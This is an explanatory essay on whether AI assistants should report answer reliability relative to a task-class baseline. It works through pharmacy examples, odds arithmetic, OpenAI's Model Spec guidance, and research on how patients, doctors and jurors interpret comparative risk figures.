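# Reporting an AI's reliability relative to what is typical for the task

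## What does it mean to report reliability relative to a baseline?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude sometimes give wrong answers, which often read as fluently as right ones, so developers and researchers have looked for ways to show users how far to trust each answer. Most of these methods state how reliable the answer is, using a percentage, a label such as "high confidence" or a phrase such as "I think". Alternatively, the assistant can tell the user when an answer is more or less reliable than its usual answers to that kind of question, and otherwise say nothing about its reliability.

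Suppose someone who takes tablets for high blood pressure asks an assistant whether a newly approved migraine drug interacts with them, and the assistant answers that it does not. Any of four messages could go with that answer (the percentages are invented):

1. A general disclaimer: "AI can make mistakes. Check important information."
2. An absolute report: "This answer is about 80% likely to be right."
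3. A flag with a reason: "This answer is less reliable than usual for questions about drug interactions, because the migraine drug is new and only one source covers it."
4. A baseline, a departure and a reason: "Answers to questions about drug interactions are right about 92% of the time. This one is 12 points less likely to be right, because the migraine drug is new and only one source covers it."

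The disclaimer would look the same under any answer. The absolute report puts this answer's reliability at 80% but doesn't show whether that is normal for such questions. The flag tells the user whether reliability is above or below normal and why, but nobody could work out the 80% from it without already knowing the 92%. Only the longest message includes everything, and it is a lot to read under every answer.

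### The basic terms

Suppose the assistant has answered 1,000 questions about drug interactions and pharmacists have found 920 of the answers correct. These questions form a task class, which is a set of tasks that share a single reported success rate. The baseline is the share of the assistant's answers in the task class that are correct, here 92%.

Now suppose that 100 of the questions concern drugs approved in the past year, and that the assistant got 80 of those right. The migraine question also concerns such a drug. If nothing else sets it apart, its answer has an 80% chance of being correct, in the sense that 80% of the answers that look the same on the available evidence are correct. If *p* is the chance that the answer is correct and *b* is the baseline, the departure is *p* − *b*, or 80 − 92 = −12 percentage points.

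Of the other 900 answers, 840 (about 93.3%) are correct, so each of the 900 has a departure of roughly +1.3 points. Departures across the two groups average to zero, as they do in any task class, because the baseline is the average of the individual chances.

A departure from the baseline also depends on how the task class is defined. If the 100 questions about new drugs were their own class, its baseline would be 80% and the migraine answer would no longer depart from it, even though the answer would be just as likely to be wrong. To interpret "less reliable than usual," users therefore need to know which tasks "usual" covers.

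A set of confidence reports can also be judged by its calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that turn out correct. Discrimination is how much more confidence correct answers receive than wrong ones. An assistant can be well calibrated without discriminating at all. If 920 of its 1,000 answers were correct and it labeled every answer "92% likely to be right", it would be perfectly calibrated over the class, but the labels would not help the user tell the correct answers from the 80 wrong ones.

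The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. Reporting 92% for every answer also scores 0.5. An assistant that reported 80% for the new drugs and 93.3% for the rest would score about 0.58. The gain is modest because 60 of the 80 errors are among the ordinary questions, where every answer gets the same confidence.

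### Why constant warnings carry so little

General disclaimers have the same defect as the constant 92%. TechRadar's *ChatGPT 5 is finally saying 'I don't know'* describes how ChatGPT and other chatbots warn users not to rely too much on their answers because of hallucinations (invented facts and sources). In the pharmacy example, such a warning accompanies all 920 correct answers and all 80 wrong ones, so a user can't learn from it whether the answer about the migraine drug is more or less reliable than the others. The warning may help a newcomer who thought the assistant never made mistakes, but presumably only the first time they read it.

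Routine hedges have the same problem. If every answer opens with "I think", readers can't learn anything from the phrase about a particular answer. A flag on the new-drug questions would appear with 20 of the 80 wrong answers (25%) and 80 of the 920 correct ones (about 9%). It would be far from perfect, but it would vary with reliability, which is the main reason for the proposal.

### The proposal and its three parts

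A relative report is a statement that an answer is more or less reliable than is usual for its task class. A flag is a relative report that appears only when the departure passes a set size, which can be written *t*. The proposal is then a rule with three cases:

- If the departure is smaller than *t* in either direction, the assistant gives its answer and adds nothing about reliability.
- If *p* is below *b* by *t* or more, the assistant adds that the answer is less reliable than usual for its task class, and gives the reason.
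- If *p* is above *b* by *t* or more, the assistant adds that the answer is more reliable than usual for its task class, and gives the reason.

With *t* at 10 points, the migraine answer gets a flag and the 900 ordinary answers do not. No answer in this class could get a favourable flag, because even 100% is only 8 points above the baseline. So where an assistant already does well, most flags will be warnings, and favourable flags will appear mainly in task classes where it does badly. The right value of *t* depends on how much errors and interruptions harm the user. Applying the rule also requires estimates of *b* and *p*. Estimating *b* requires a record of checked answers, and estimating *p* requires some sign in the case at hand that this answer differs from the rest.

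The rule combines three choices: comparing reliability with a baseline, reporting only departures, and giving a reason. A developer could make any one of them without the others. An assistant could compare every answer with the baseline and print "about as reliable as usual" most of the time. It could also report on only some answers but select them by a fixed threshold, showing a message such as "80% likely to be right" whenever the chance of being right fell below, say, 85%. And it could give a reason with any kind of report, or leave reasons out.

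An absolute rule and a relative rule would both flag the migraine answer in the pharmacy example, but they can give different results on other tasks. Suppose the assistant predicts the outcome of lawsuits correctly 55% of the time. A typical prediction is far below the 85% line but no less reliable than usual, so only the absolute rule would trigger a warning. For unit conversions, where the baseline might be 99.9%, a conversion with an 88% chance of being right is above the absolute line but nearly 12 points below the baseline, so only the relative rule would flag it. Which rule is better depends largely on whether the user already knows that lawsuits are hard to predict and conversions are not.

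Designs that researchers have shown to users tend to be absolute reports. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight American chatbot users about mock-ups of a conversation on a medication's side effects. One answer had high confidence and the next had low confidence. The designs showed this with labels, percentages (85% and 30%), labels that opened to give more detail, and wording such as "I can't confirm this information". None of these compares the answer with the chatbot's usual performance. Another mock-up had a panel explaining that the rating was based on the quality of the sources, but it didn't make that comparison either.

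Interview participants also disagreed about what a confidence percentage meant. Some took it to be the chance that the answer was correct. Others took it to be the proportion of the answer that was accurate, or the proportion that came from the cited source, and one thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked. Several switched between interpretations during a single interview. Interviews with eight people aged 16 to 29 can't show how common each interpretation is, but they do show that a figure like "80%" needs an explanation.

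Here, reliability means the chance that the whole answer is correct. A baseline also needs a clear definition of "correct". For example, "92% correct" is ambiguous until we decide whether an answer that names the right drug interaction but the wrong dose counts as a success.

### What developers ask of their models

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour, has a section on expressing uncertainty (OpenAI, 2025). Its rule of thumb is that a model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. The model should be more explicit when it is less certain or when a mistake would be more serious. By default, it should use conversational language and give percentages only if the user or developer asks for them. Where the source of the doubt might matter, the model should name it, as in "If my sources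 are correct".

OpenAI also ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. On this ranking, a hedge makes a right answer worse and a wrong answer better, so hedges help most when they fall on wrong answers, which requires discrimination. But the ranking doesn't measure the gaps between outcomes, so we can't use it to determine how doubtful an answer must be before a hedge is worthwhile.

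Two of the proposal's three parts thus had some counterpart in the 2025 text. OpenAI wanted models to express doubt selectively, based on how it would affect the user's behaviour rather than how far reliability departed from the usual level, and to give reasons where they were relevant. The section had no counterpart to the third part, which is to compare an answer with the model's usual record on similar tasks.

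Two examples in the 2025 Spec show how much this matters. An MD5 hash is a string of characters computed from a piece of text by a fixed procedure. Without a tool to compute it, a language model can usually only recall a hash it has memorised. The hash of "hello" appears widely online, and OpenAI wanted the model simply to state it. Adding "If I remember correctly" before the right hash counted as a minor fault. For "gremlin", whose hash the model had not memorised, OpenAI wanted it to admit doubt and recommend a proper tool.

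If we treat "hashes without a tool" as a task class with a very low baseline, "gremlin" is the ordinary case, so a model that reported only departures from that baseline would give its bad guess without comment. It would flag "hello" as more reliable than usual. OpenAI's 2025 guidance asks for the reverse, because it is based on the absolute level of doubt. A defender of the proposal could reply that users who know how badly language models do at hashes need no warning about "gremlin". That seems right, but plenty of users do not know this.

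The 2025 Spec came closest to a relative standard in its section on lying, where OpenAI told the model to be forthright about its confidence and capabilities, especially about anything a reasonable user "might find surprising or consequential". An answer much less reliable than usual would surprise a user who had come to expect the usual reliability. But this standard depends on the user's expectations, which may differ from the assistant's measured success rate.

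OpenAI revised the Spec on 29 October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, described a reorganisation around five values, one of them honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), that value includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about. The revision retired most of the detailed style guidance, so the 2025 instructions on phrasing are better read as a record of earlier policy than as current policy.

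The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them "philosophically and practically similar". He also noted that guidelines, which included the uncertainty section in 2025, remain weak defaults that context can override. Neither his general verdict nor the press summary mentions a new duty to compare answers with a baseline, and truthfulness about uncertainty does not by itself require such a comparison. The Spec is a statement of aims, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" it.

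Anthropic sets out what it wants from its Claude models in a document it calls a constitution. When it announced the document, Anthropic wrote that it wants Claude to hold "high standards of honesty." Both of the two policies can meet a requirement this general, since "80% likely to be right" and "less reliable than usual" can each be truthful.

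## What does a departure from the baseline tell someone who may not know the baseline?

In a variant of the pharmacy example, the assistant again gets 840 of the 900 ordinary questions about drug interactions right, but now only 60 of the 100 questions about new drugs. The baseline is now 90%, and the assistant flags its new-drug answers. Even if the flag also gives the size of the departure, a user who doesn't know the baseline still has to guess it, and their conclusion about how reliable the flagged answers are depends on that guess.

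### The odds formula

The odds that an answer is right are the chance that it is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. At 90% the odds are 9, or nine right answers for each wrong one. At 60% they are 1.5, a sixth of the usual odds. In general:

odds for this answer = baseline odds × factor

Turing called this the factor principle in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015), a Second World War paper that stayed secret for decades. The factor is the probability of the evidence if a theory is true, divided by the probability of the evidence if the theory is false. Here the theory is that the answer is right, and the evidence is the flag. The flag appears on 60 of the 900 right answers (6.7%) and 40 of the 100 wrong ones (40%), so the factor is 6.7 divided by 40, which is again a sixth.

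A relative report gives only the factor by which the odds change, so the user has to supply the baseline odds. If the report puts the odds that a flagged answer is right at one-sixth of the usual odds, someone who believes the assistant is right 99% of the time starts from odds of 99, divides by six to get 16.5, and infers that the answer is about 94% likely to be right. Someone who believes the baseline is 70% starts from 2.33, ends at 0.39, and infers 28%. Although the warning is accurate and both users do the arithmetic correctly, the first trusts the flagged answer more than even a typical answer deserves, and the second may throw out an answer that is more likely right than wrong.

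Logarithms show how the wrong guess affects the result. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so multiplying the odds by the factor adds the factor's logarithm to the log-odds. In Turing's unit, the deciban, log-odds are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds. Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II*, judged that a deciban or half a deciban is about the smallest change in evidence that human intuition can perceive. The baseline of 90% is 9.54 decibans. The flag subtracts 7.78, leaving 1.76, or odds of 1.5.

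The estimate of the user who assumes 99% is 10.4 decibans too high both before and after the flag. In percentages, however, it is 9 points too high before the flag and 34 points too high after it. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) makes the same point about moving a medical score from one base rate to another, where the error in log-odds stays the same size but the error in probability may grow or shrink.

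### When a ranking beats the model's own figure

Printing the model's own confidence would spare the user this guesswork, but only if the figure is accurate. A model that inflates all its odds sixfold would report 98% where the true chance is 90%, and 90% where the true chance is 60%. The reported odds still fall to a sixth (from 54 to 9), and applying that factor to a measured baseline of 90% gives the correct 60%.

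Real models don't err so neatly, but some come close enough for the method to help. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. After an audit they kept 87. The model's average stated chance of success was 61.7%, and it solved nine, or 10.3%. (These were forecasts made before the attempt, not ratings of finished answers, but the arithmetic is the same.)

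The researchers scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. The model scored 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering "50%" every time. A constant forecast of 10.3% would have scored about 0.093.

The model's ranking of the conjectures was much better than its probabilities, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved 4 of the 17 conjectures that it had rated at 75% or higher, and 5 of the other 70. The odds of success were 9 to 78 overall and 4 to 13 in the top group, so they were higher in that group by a factor of 8/3. A mathematician who knows the 10.3% baseline and applies that factor gets the group's actual success rate, 23.5%, while one who takes the model's own 61.7% as the baseline gets 81%.

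Most of the gain in accuracy comes from the baseline, though. Forecasting 23.5% for the top group and 7.1% for the rest would have scored about 0.089, barely better than the baseline's 0.093. Even that comparison favors the group forecasts, because they come from the same 87 outcomes used to score them. There were only nine successes, and a single argument sometimes settled several linked problems.

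A developer who has a set of checked answers can also correct the model's stated confidence directly. Platt scaling, a standard method, multiplies the log-odds of the stated confidence by a slope and adds a shift, both fitted to the checked answers. A positive slope preserves the ranking of answers by confidence, and the slope was positive for all 22 pairs of model and task in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026). In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tried the method on models that answer questions about medical images. On open-ended questions, it cut the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy from 0.419 to 0.042 and left the AUROC unchanged.

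An AI's confidence figures can rank its answers well even when the figures themselves are badly wrong, so a relative report with a measured baseline can be more useful than a raw figure. But the checked answers used to measure the baseline may also let the developer report a corrected figure, such as "60% likely to be right", which doesn't require the user to guess the baseline. The relative report isn't necessarily better than that corrected figure. It has an advantage when checked answers are scarce, because estimating one success rate takes fewer of them than fitting a correction. In that case, the ranking can show whether an answer is more or less likely than usual to be right, but probably not by how much.

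The amount of correction needed also varies a lot between models. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions with images, all eight models in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) were overconfident on average, by as much as 59.6 points. But in *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four of their question types.

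*Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports confidence errors in both directions. Microsoft-Decision-1 was heavily overconfident but ranked its answers well (AUROC 0.811), and a measured baseline helps most in that situation. GPT-6 Luna slightly understated its accuracy, so a fixed 90% cut-off sent 37 of its Spanish answers for review, only three of which were wrong.

### What the user needs in order to decode the message

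If the developer reports only a factor, the user can interpret it when both have the same baseline in mind, mean the same task class by "usual", and measure the departure on the same scale.

A doctor can weigh a test result correctly and still misjudge the chance of disease by starting from the wrong estimate. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, asked 553 primary care practitioners to estimate the chance of disease before and after a test. In one case, a man had foul-smelling urine but no pain, and the possible diagnosis was a urinary tract infection. The practitioners' estimates implied that a positive urine culture multiplied the odds of infection by a median factor of 9, exactly what the evidence supports. But their median starting estimate was 20%, when the evidence put it at 1% or less. Their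 median estimate after a positive culture was 80%, when the right figure was at most 8.3%. The implied factor also varied widely, from 5.1 among trainee doctors to 16.9 among fully qualified ones.

In forensic science, many experts recommend reporting only the factor, which they call a likelihood ratio. Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, describe how the person deciding the case should multiply it by their own prior odds. This makes sense in court because jurors hear evidence that the forensic expert has not weighed. That reason doesn't apply to an AI assistant, because the missing number is the assistant's own success rate, which the developer is much better placed to know than the user.

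Disagreement about the task class can distort the result in either direction. If the user takes "usual" to mean all the assistant's answers, and 97% of those are right, the same flag lowers their estimate to 84%. If a pharmacist already knows that the assistant does badly on new drugs and so starts from 60%, applying the factor again lowers the estimate to 20%. Turing multiplied factors only when the pieces of evidence were independent, given the truth or falsity of the theory. The pharmacist's prior knowledge and the flag both rest on the newness of the drug, so the pharmacist has counted the same evidence twice.

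Naming the class reduces both risks. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for writers of patient decision aids, similarly objects to "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because the sentence doesn't identify the group to which the 10% applies.

Words convey the size of the factor poorly. One forensic scale that Morrison and colleagues reproduce uses "weak support" for factors from 2 up to 10. The flag in the pharmacy example would therefore count as weak support for the answer being wrong, even though it raises the chance of error from 10% to 40%. With a 90% baseline, factors in that range leave the answer anywhere between 82% and about 47% likely to be right. The boundaries are arbitrary and differ between scales. An earlier review that Morrison and colleagues quote found that people interpret such phrases very differently but tend to put them in roughly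 the right order. A reader who sees one answer described as "slightly less reliable" and another as "much less reliable" may therefore learn which is worse, but not how unreliable either one is.

### Ratios, percentage points and odds

Even in numbers, the fall from 90% to 60% can be described accurately in several ways. The table shows the chance of being right that a user would infer from each description, depending on the baseline they assume.

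| Message | Assumes 99% | Assumes 90% (correct) | Assumes 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four times as likely to be wrong as usual | 96% | 60% | Impossible |
| Two thirds as likely to be right as usual | 66% | 60% | 47% |
| 30 percentage points less likely to be right than usual | 69% | 60% | 40% |
| Odds of being right are a sixth of usual | 94% | 60% | 28% |

A ratio of error rates leaves out how many more errors to expect. "Twice as likely to be wrong" means one extra error per hundred answers in a task class where the typical error rate is 1%, and thirty extra where it is 30%. *What's the Risk* gives a medical example in which risks of 0.2% against 0.1% and 90% against 45% both produce a ratio of 2.

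Small risks can also sound alarming when expressed as ratios. In *Treatment decision-making and the form of risk communication*, respondents considered a medication that doubled a very low risk of breast cancer. The share recommending the medication fell by more than two thirds when they saw the increase only as a ratio, and by less when they saw the absolute risks. If AI users react the same way, error ratios would cause needless alarm mainly where the assistant is most accurate.

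Ratios of odds are the best of these for calculation because they never produce an impossible result. They are a bad choice for a message, since readers commonly mistake them for ratios of probability. *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* gives the example of a drug with 85% survival against 70% on placebo. The odds of survival are 2.4 times as high, but the chance is only 1.2 times as high. A user who made this mistake with the flag would divide 90% by six and conclude that the answer was 15% likely to be right. Medical training may not prevent such errors. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* cites a study in which 34% of estimates were successful when the information came as a likelihood ratio, against 73% when it came as a graphic.

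Differences in percentage points are the safest of these comparisons to state. They need only subtraction, and the user's estimate is off by no more than their assumed baseline is, so the user who assumes 99% ends up 9 points too high instead of 34. But they don't show how much errors change in proportion. A 5-point drop from 99% multiplies errors by six, while the same drop from 60% increases them by only an eighth.

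Giving both levels as counts and naming the task class is safer still: "About 90 in 100 of this assistant's answers about drug interactions are right. For drugs approved in the past year, it is about 60 in 100." The user doesn't have to guess a baseline or multiply anything, but the message is longer and is now an absolute figure with a comparison attached. If there is room for only one number, the 60 is more useful than the factor, because the user has to decide whether to rely on this answer. A developer who has only a ranking could still write "wrong more often than usual for questions about drug interactions", which gives the direction without implying a size.

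## How do people understand "higher than usual" compared with a number?

A user who knows that an answer is 60% likely to be right, and that 90% is usual for the task, could decide whether to rely on it from the 60% alone. Research on medical risk and court evidence suggests that many people would also give considerable weight to the 90%. Little of this research involves AI, but the messages studied also contain a level, a comparison or both.

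### When the comparison outweighs the number

*Disclosure and rationality* (Schwartz, 2009) describes an experiment that the psychologist William Klein published in 1997. Some participants learned that they had a 60% chance of causing a car accident in their lifetime, against an average of 80%. Others learned that their chance was 30%, against an average of 10%. The 60% group judged themselves safer drivers than the 30% group did, and were less interested in driving carefully.

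*How People Use Information About Changes in Infections and Disease Prevalence* (Jung and Albarracín, 2023) cites Klein and a 2002 paper by Harris and colleagues for a similar result about a fictitious pancreatic disease. People told their risk was 30% and above average were more concerned than people told it was 60% and below average.

Suppose an AI writes a piece of code that has a 30% chance of being wrong, where 10% is usual, and guesses an MD5 hash with a 60% chance of being wrong, where 80% is usual. Users who reacted to these chances as Klein's drivers did to the chance of an accident would worry more about the code, although the hash is twice as likely to be wrong. An assistant that reported only departures from the usual error rate would encourage this mistake, because it would present the hash as more reliable than usual.

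Klein varied people's own risk and the average together, so his result doesn't show how much the comparison matters when their own risk stays the same. In *If I'm better than average, then I'm ok?*, Fagerlin, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel (2007) held that risk constant. They asked 249 women visiting a hospital cafeteria to imagine a 6% chance of developing breast cancer within five years. Some read that the average woman's risk was 3%, the others that it was 12%. All then read about a pill that would halve their risk. Its side effects included hot flashes for most women, cataracts for 1–2%, and a stroke or heart attack for fewer than 1%.

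Women who believed their risk was above average gave a mean rating of 2.79 for their likelihood of taking the pill, against 2.23 among those who believed it was below average. They were also more inclined to think that the pill would reduce their risk significantly (3.15 against 2.73), although it cut the risk from 6% to 3% in both groups. The women were only imagining the decision, and Schwartz doubts that a difference of roughly half a point would change what many real patients do.

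No group in the experiment saw the 6% without an average, so the gap could mean that "above average" alarmed some women, that "below average" reassured others, or both. Schwartz mentions earlier research in which "below average" had a clear effect and "above average" a smaller one, perhaps because people defend themselves against bad news. If AI users are similar, "more reliable than usual" will lower their caution more than "less reliable than usual" will raise it, and favourable flags will need more care than warnings. *Adherence of Internet-Based Cancer Risk Assessment Tools to Best Practices* lists comparison with an average person as something to consider, but similarly warns that people who hear only that they are below average may lose interest in prevention.

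Comparisons seem to influence people less when the risk is a side effect of a treatment than when it is the disease itself.

### Direction against level

Jung and Albarracín tested a different comparison, between the present and the recent past. Their American participants saw graphs of an infectious disease in various regions. Each graph showed new infections rising or falling, as well as the prevalence (the total number or rate of cases). Participants rated how likely they would be to catch the disease if they lived there, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (a great deal). The table shows how much each kind of information changed the average rating.

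| Participants | What each person saw | Prevalence given as | Effect of rising rather than falling | Effect of higher prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 314 | Both directions, two levels | Total cases | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| 318 | Both directions, two levels | Cases per million | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| 572 | One direction, five levels | Cases per million | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| 736 | One direction, five levels | Total cases | 0.27 | 0.36 |

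When each person saw both rising and falling infections, direction affected perceived risk more than prevalence did. The effect of prevalence was too small to be statistically significant in the experiment that used rates per million, even though rates should have been easier to interpret than raw totals. Prevalence had more influence when each person saw only rising or only falling infections. Its effect was then larger than that of direction in one experiment and about the same in the other. Prevalence also mattered more to people who saw infections rising than to people who saw them falling.

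Jung and Albarracín explain this by arguing that people rely on information that helps them tell one case from another. If every graph slopes upward, the slope can't distinguish a dangerous region from a safe one, so people turn to the number of cases. Part of the change may also come from the range of prevalence levels compared. The prevalence effects in the two lower rows compare the lowest of five levels with the highest, and the researchers took those levels from the actual spread of COVID-19 rates across US states. The upper rows compare only two levels, set on either side of an average for respiratory diseases. The researchers reject differences in the levels as an explanation for their results, but a wider range would tend to produce a bigger effect.

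Participants had good reason to consider whether infections were rising or falling, because rising infections mean more danger ahead. But many of them paid too little attention to how common the disease already was.

Flags vary from answer to answer, while the baseline is the same for every answer in a task class. If Jung and Albarracín's explanation is right, users would come to watch the flags and forget the baseline. That does little harm when the baseline is 99%, but it could do a lot when the assistant is right only 55% of the time, because an unflagged answer is then still close to a coin toss.

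They also cite earlier work by Klein in which people cared more about whether they were above or below average than by how much. A user might then react similarly to an answer 5 points below the baseline and one 40 points below it if both are labeled "less reliable than usual". This is a reason to state the size of the difference, or at least not to flag small ones.

### What people make of a number alone

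A number without a comparison also causes problems. Terek, Del Rosario and colleagues (2022), in *Attitudes among Parents towards Return of Disease-Related Polygenic Risk Scores*, interviewed 40 African American and Hispanic parents about imaginary genetic reports on their children. A polygenic risk score combines the effects of many genetic variants into one estimate. The reports labelled a 2% risk of type 2 diabetes within ten years and a 9.1% risk of asthma as "high", but didn't give the risk for an ordinary child.

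Many parents read these figures as low. One asked why the report called it a high risk, and another wondered, "wouldn't everybody be 2%?" Half of the parents still preferred the percentage, a format they found familiar from daily life, while 37% preferred a version that described how many times higher the risk was. Preferring the percentage didn't mean they could judge the risk, because they had no way of telling whether 2% was unusual.

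People who lack a baseline often supply a wrong one. The Ashkenazi Jewish women surveyed for *Measuring, and identifying predictors of, women's perceptions* thought on average that more than 20% of Australian women would develop breast cancer, but the actual figure was 9%. If a woman who believes this learns that her own risk is 12%, she will think she is well below average, though she is a third above it. If she learns only that her risk is a third higher than average, she will put it at about 27% or more. She could misunderstand either message unless it also gave the 9% average.

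People also misjudge comparisons they make themselves. Moore and Small (2007) found that people tend to rate themselves better than others when a task is easy and worse than others when it is hard. They know more about their own performance than about other people's, so when they do very well or very badly, they assume that others' results were less extreme. Accurate information about how others did weakened the effect. Someone who sees an AI answer an easy question well could make the same mistake and conclude that the answer is better than usual, even though the AI gets nearly all such questions right.

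Giving people a comparison can also make their interpretation of a number depend less on how it is written. Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, surveyed 5,520 people in the UK during the summer of 2020. In one experiment, 700 of them rated five risks of dying from COVID-19 after infection, from 0.1% to 20%, on a slider marked only "very low risk" and "very high risk" at its ends. People who saw only the number rated all five risks as higher when they were written as frequencies, such as "120 in 1000", than as the equivalent percentages, such as 12%. Among people who also saw the risks for healthy men of several ages, the difference was significant only for the 1% risk.

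A third group saw each number with a description of the person at risk, and a fourth saw numbers that the researchers had deliberately mismatched with the descriptions. The fourth group rated a 0.1% risk for an 85-year-old man with diabetes and a heart condition as higher than a 20% risk for a healthy man of 30. Anyone who knows about COVID-19 has good reason to doubt both figures, so these ratings may not reflect a failure to understand percentages. But they do suggest that a percentage has limited influence when it conflicts with what people think they already know. An AI user who sees "60% likely to be right" under the answer to a seemingly trivial question may likewise trust their impression of the question over the number.

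In their final experiment, with 2,500 people, Freeman and colleagues tested five complete displays, some of which added the risks for people of other ages or the risk of dying from seasonal flu. The planned comparisons between displays showed no significant differences in perceived risk, worry, ease of understanding or concern about risky activities, though the researchers warn that their strict statistical correction may have hidden small effects. These displays listed other people's risks and left readers to draw the conclusion, whereas the women in the breast cancer experiment were told that they were above or below average. Perhaps the words "above average" or "below average" affect readers more than the figures they are based on.

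In Freeman and colleagues' interviews, three of eight people misunderstood statements about how a person's risk ranked in the population. They could take "75% of people have a higher risk than you" to mean a 75% risk of dying. If an AI developer wrote "more reliable than 75% of answers", some users would probably read it as "75% likely to be right".

### Why "likely" is already partly relative

The absolute reports so far have been numbers, but assistants more often use words, and the meaning of those words depends on what the reader expects. In 1986 the psychologists Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox showed that people attach higher numbers to the same probability word when the event is common. The effect was stronger for words such as "likely" and "possible" than for words that express a low probability. Weber and Hilton found the same effect of how common an event is in 1990 with medical events,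 and found that the event's severity also affected the numbers people chose.

Suppose an assistant says that a unit conversion is "probably right" and says the same about its prediction of a lawsuit. A reader who expects conversions to be nearly perfect might take the phrase to mean 95% for the conversion and 65% for the lawsuit. These figures are invented, but Wallsten and colleagues found a difference in the same direction. The reader has combined the phrase with a baseline, much as the odds formula combines a factor with a baseline.

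Replacing "probably right" with "less reliable than usual" is a smaller change than it seems, because both need a baseline that the user may not have. "Probably right" has some absolute content, since hardly anyone would take it to mean 10%, whereas an answer that is "less reliable than usual" could have almost any chance of being right. For conversions, "probably right" may also work as a warning, because a reader who expected a plain statement will notice the hedge.

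The genetic reports show the same thing. They called a 2% chance of diabetes "high risk" because it was high compared with other children's, but the phrase sounds as if it describes the absolute risk. The parents saw the label without the comparison, and some rejected the label.

### What jurors do with a factor

Researchers have tested how ordinary people respond to forensic likelihood ratios, where the expert reports only the factor.

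In two experiments published in 2013, Martire and colleagues had participants read a summary of a larceny trial. The strength of the expert's evidence varied, and the expert stated it either in words or as a number. Participants changed their belief in the defendant's guilt by far less than the odds formula requires. Words and numbers had broadly similar effects, except when the evidence gave only weak support for guilt. Participants then tended to become *less* confident that the defendant was guilty, especially if the expert used words. This reversal didn't occur with weak evidence of innocence. A plausible explanation is that people expect strong evidence from a prosecution, so weak evidence disappoints them.

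Thompson and Newman compared DNA evidence with shoeprint evidence in a 2015 experiment with 541 online participants. Stronger DNA evidence led to more convictions however the expert expressed its strength. Stronger shoeprint evidence did so only when the expert gave the chance that a random person would match, not when the expert used a likelihood ratio or its equivalent in words. Many participants also misread the testimony, for example by taking a figure about the evidence as the chance that the defendant had left the trace. In the review that supplied the verbal scale discussed earlier, Morrison and colleagues concluded that existing research can't settle which format people understand best.

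If AI users under-react as the mock jurors did, they will remain too trusting after a flag even when they know the baseline. For example, if a flag should lower a user's confidence from 90% to 60%, a user who moves only half as far in log-odds will end up at about 79%.

A mildly favourable flag such as "slightly more reliable than usual" could lower a user's trust in an answer if they had assumed the assistant was always right. Like weak evidence of guilt, the flag offers support, but less than some people expected. This is a guess, because nobody in the juror experiments was judging an AI, but it would be easy to test before release.

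The finding that jurors adjust the odds too little seems to conflict with the finding that drivers let a comparison override their own risk. The two are compatible if people notice the direction of a comparison but neglect its size. Direction alone can make someone whose 60% risk is below average feel safer than someone whose 30% risk is above average. A juror also needs the size, to know whether to multiply the odds by 5 or by 5,000.

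### Is it irrational to respond to the comparison?

Fagerlin and colleagues concluded that doctors who want patients to make informed decisions should probably not tell them the average risk. In their view, a woman should take the pill if its benefits to her outweigh its harms, regardless of other women's risks.

Schwartz, a bioethicist, sets out the reasoning with expected utility theory. Each possible outcome has a utility, which is its value to the person. An action's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability, and a rational person chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Schwartz invents two women who both have a 6% risk of breast cancer, which the pill would cut to 3%. He calculates whether each should take it, and neither calculation uses the average woman's risk. On a scale where 1 is the best outcome, the first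 woman gives life with breast cancer a utility of 0.8 and life with hot flashes 0.95. Her expected utility is 0.988 without the pill and 0.944 with it, once the other side effects are included, so she should refuse it. The second gives life with breast cancer 0.6 and doesn't mind hot flashes. Her expected utility is 0.976 without the pill and 0.987 with it, so she should take it.

Withholding the average is justified only if one also assumes that information with no bearing on the probability or utility of any outcome can't improve a decision and may spoil it. Schwartz thinks this is false. A woman may hear "6%" and go on acting as though her risk were close to zero. If she then learns that 6% is above average, she may judge the danger more accurately and choose better by the standard of expected utility itself. He accepts that the opposite can happen, as when a woman who already exaggerates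 her risk hears that it is above average, and only evidence can show which is more common.

He also argues that some women want their risk to be no higher than average for its own sake, much as people want to be healthy, so the comparison does affect their utility. He adds that most patients ask for the information, and that people who aren't given an average imagine one and compare themselves with it anyway.

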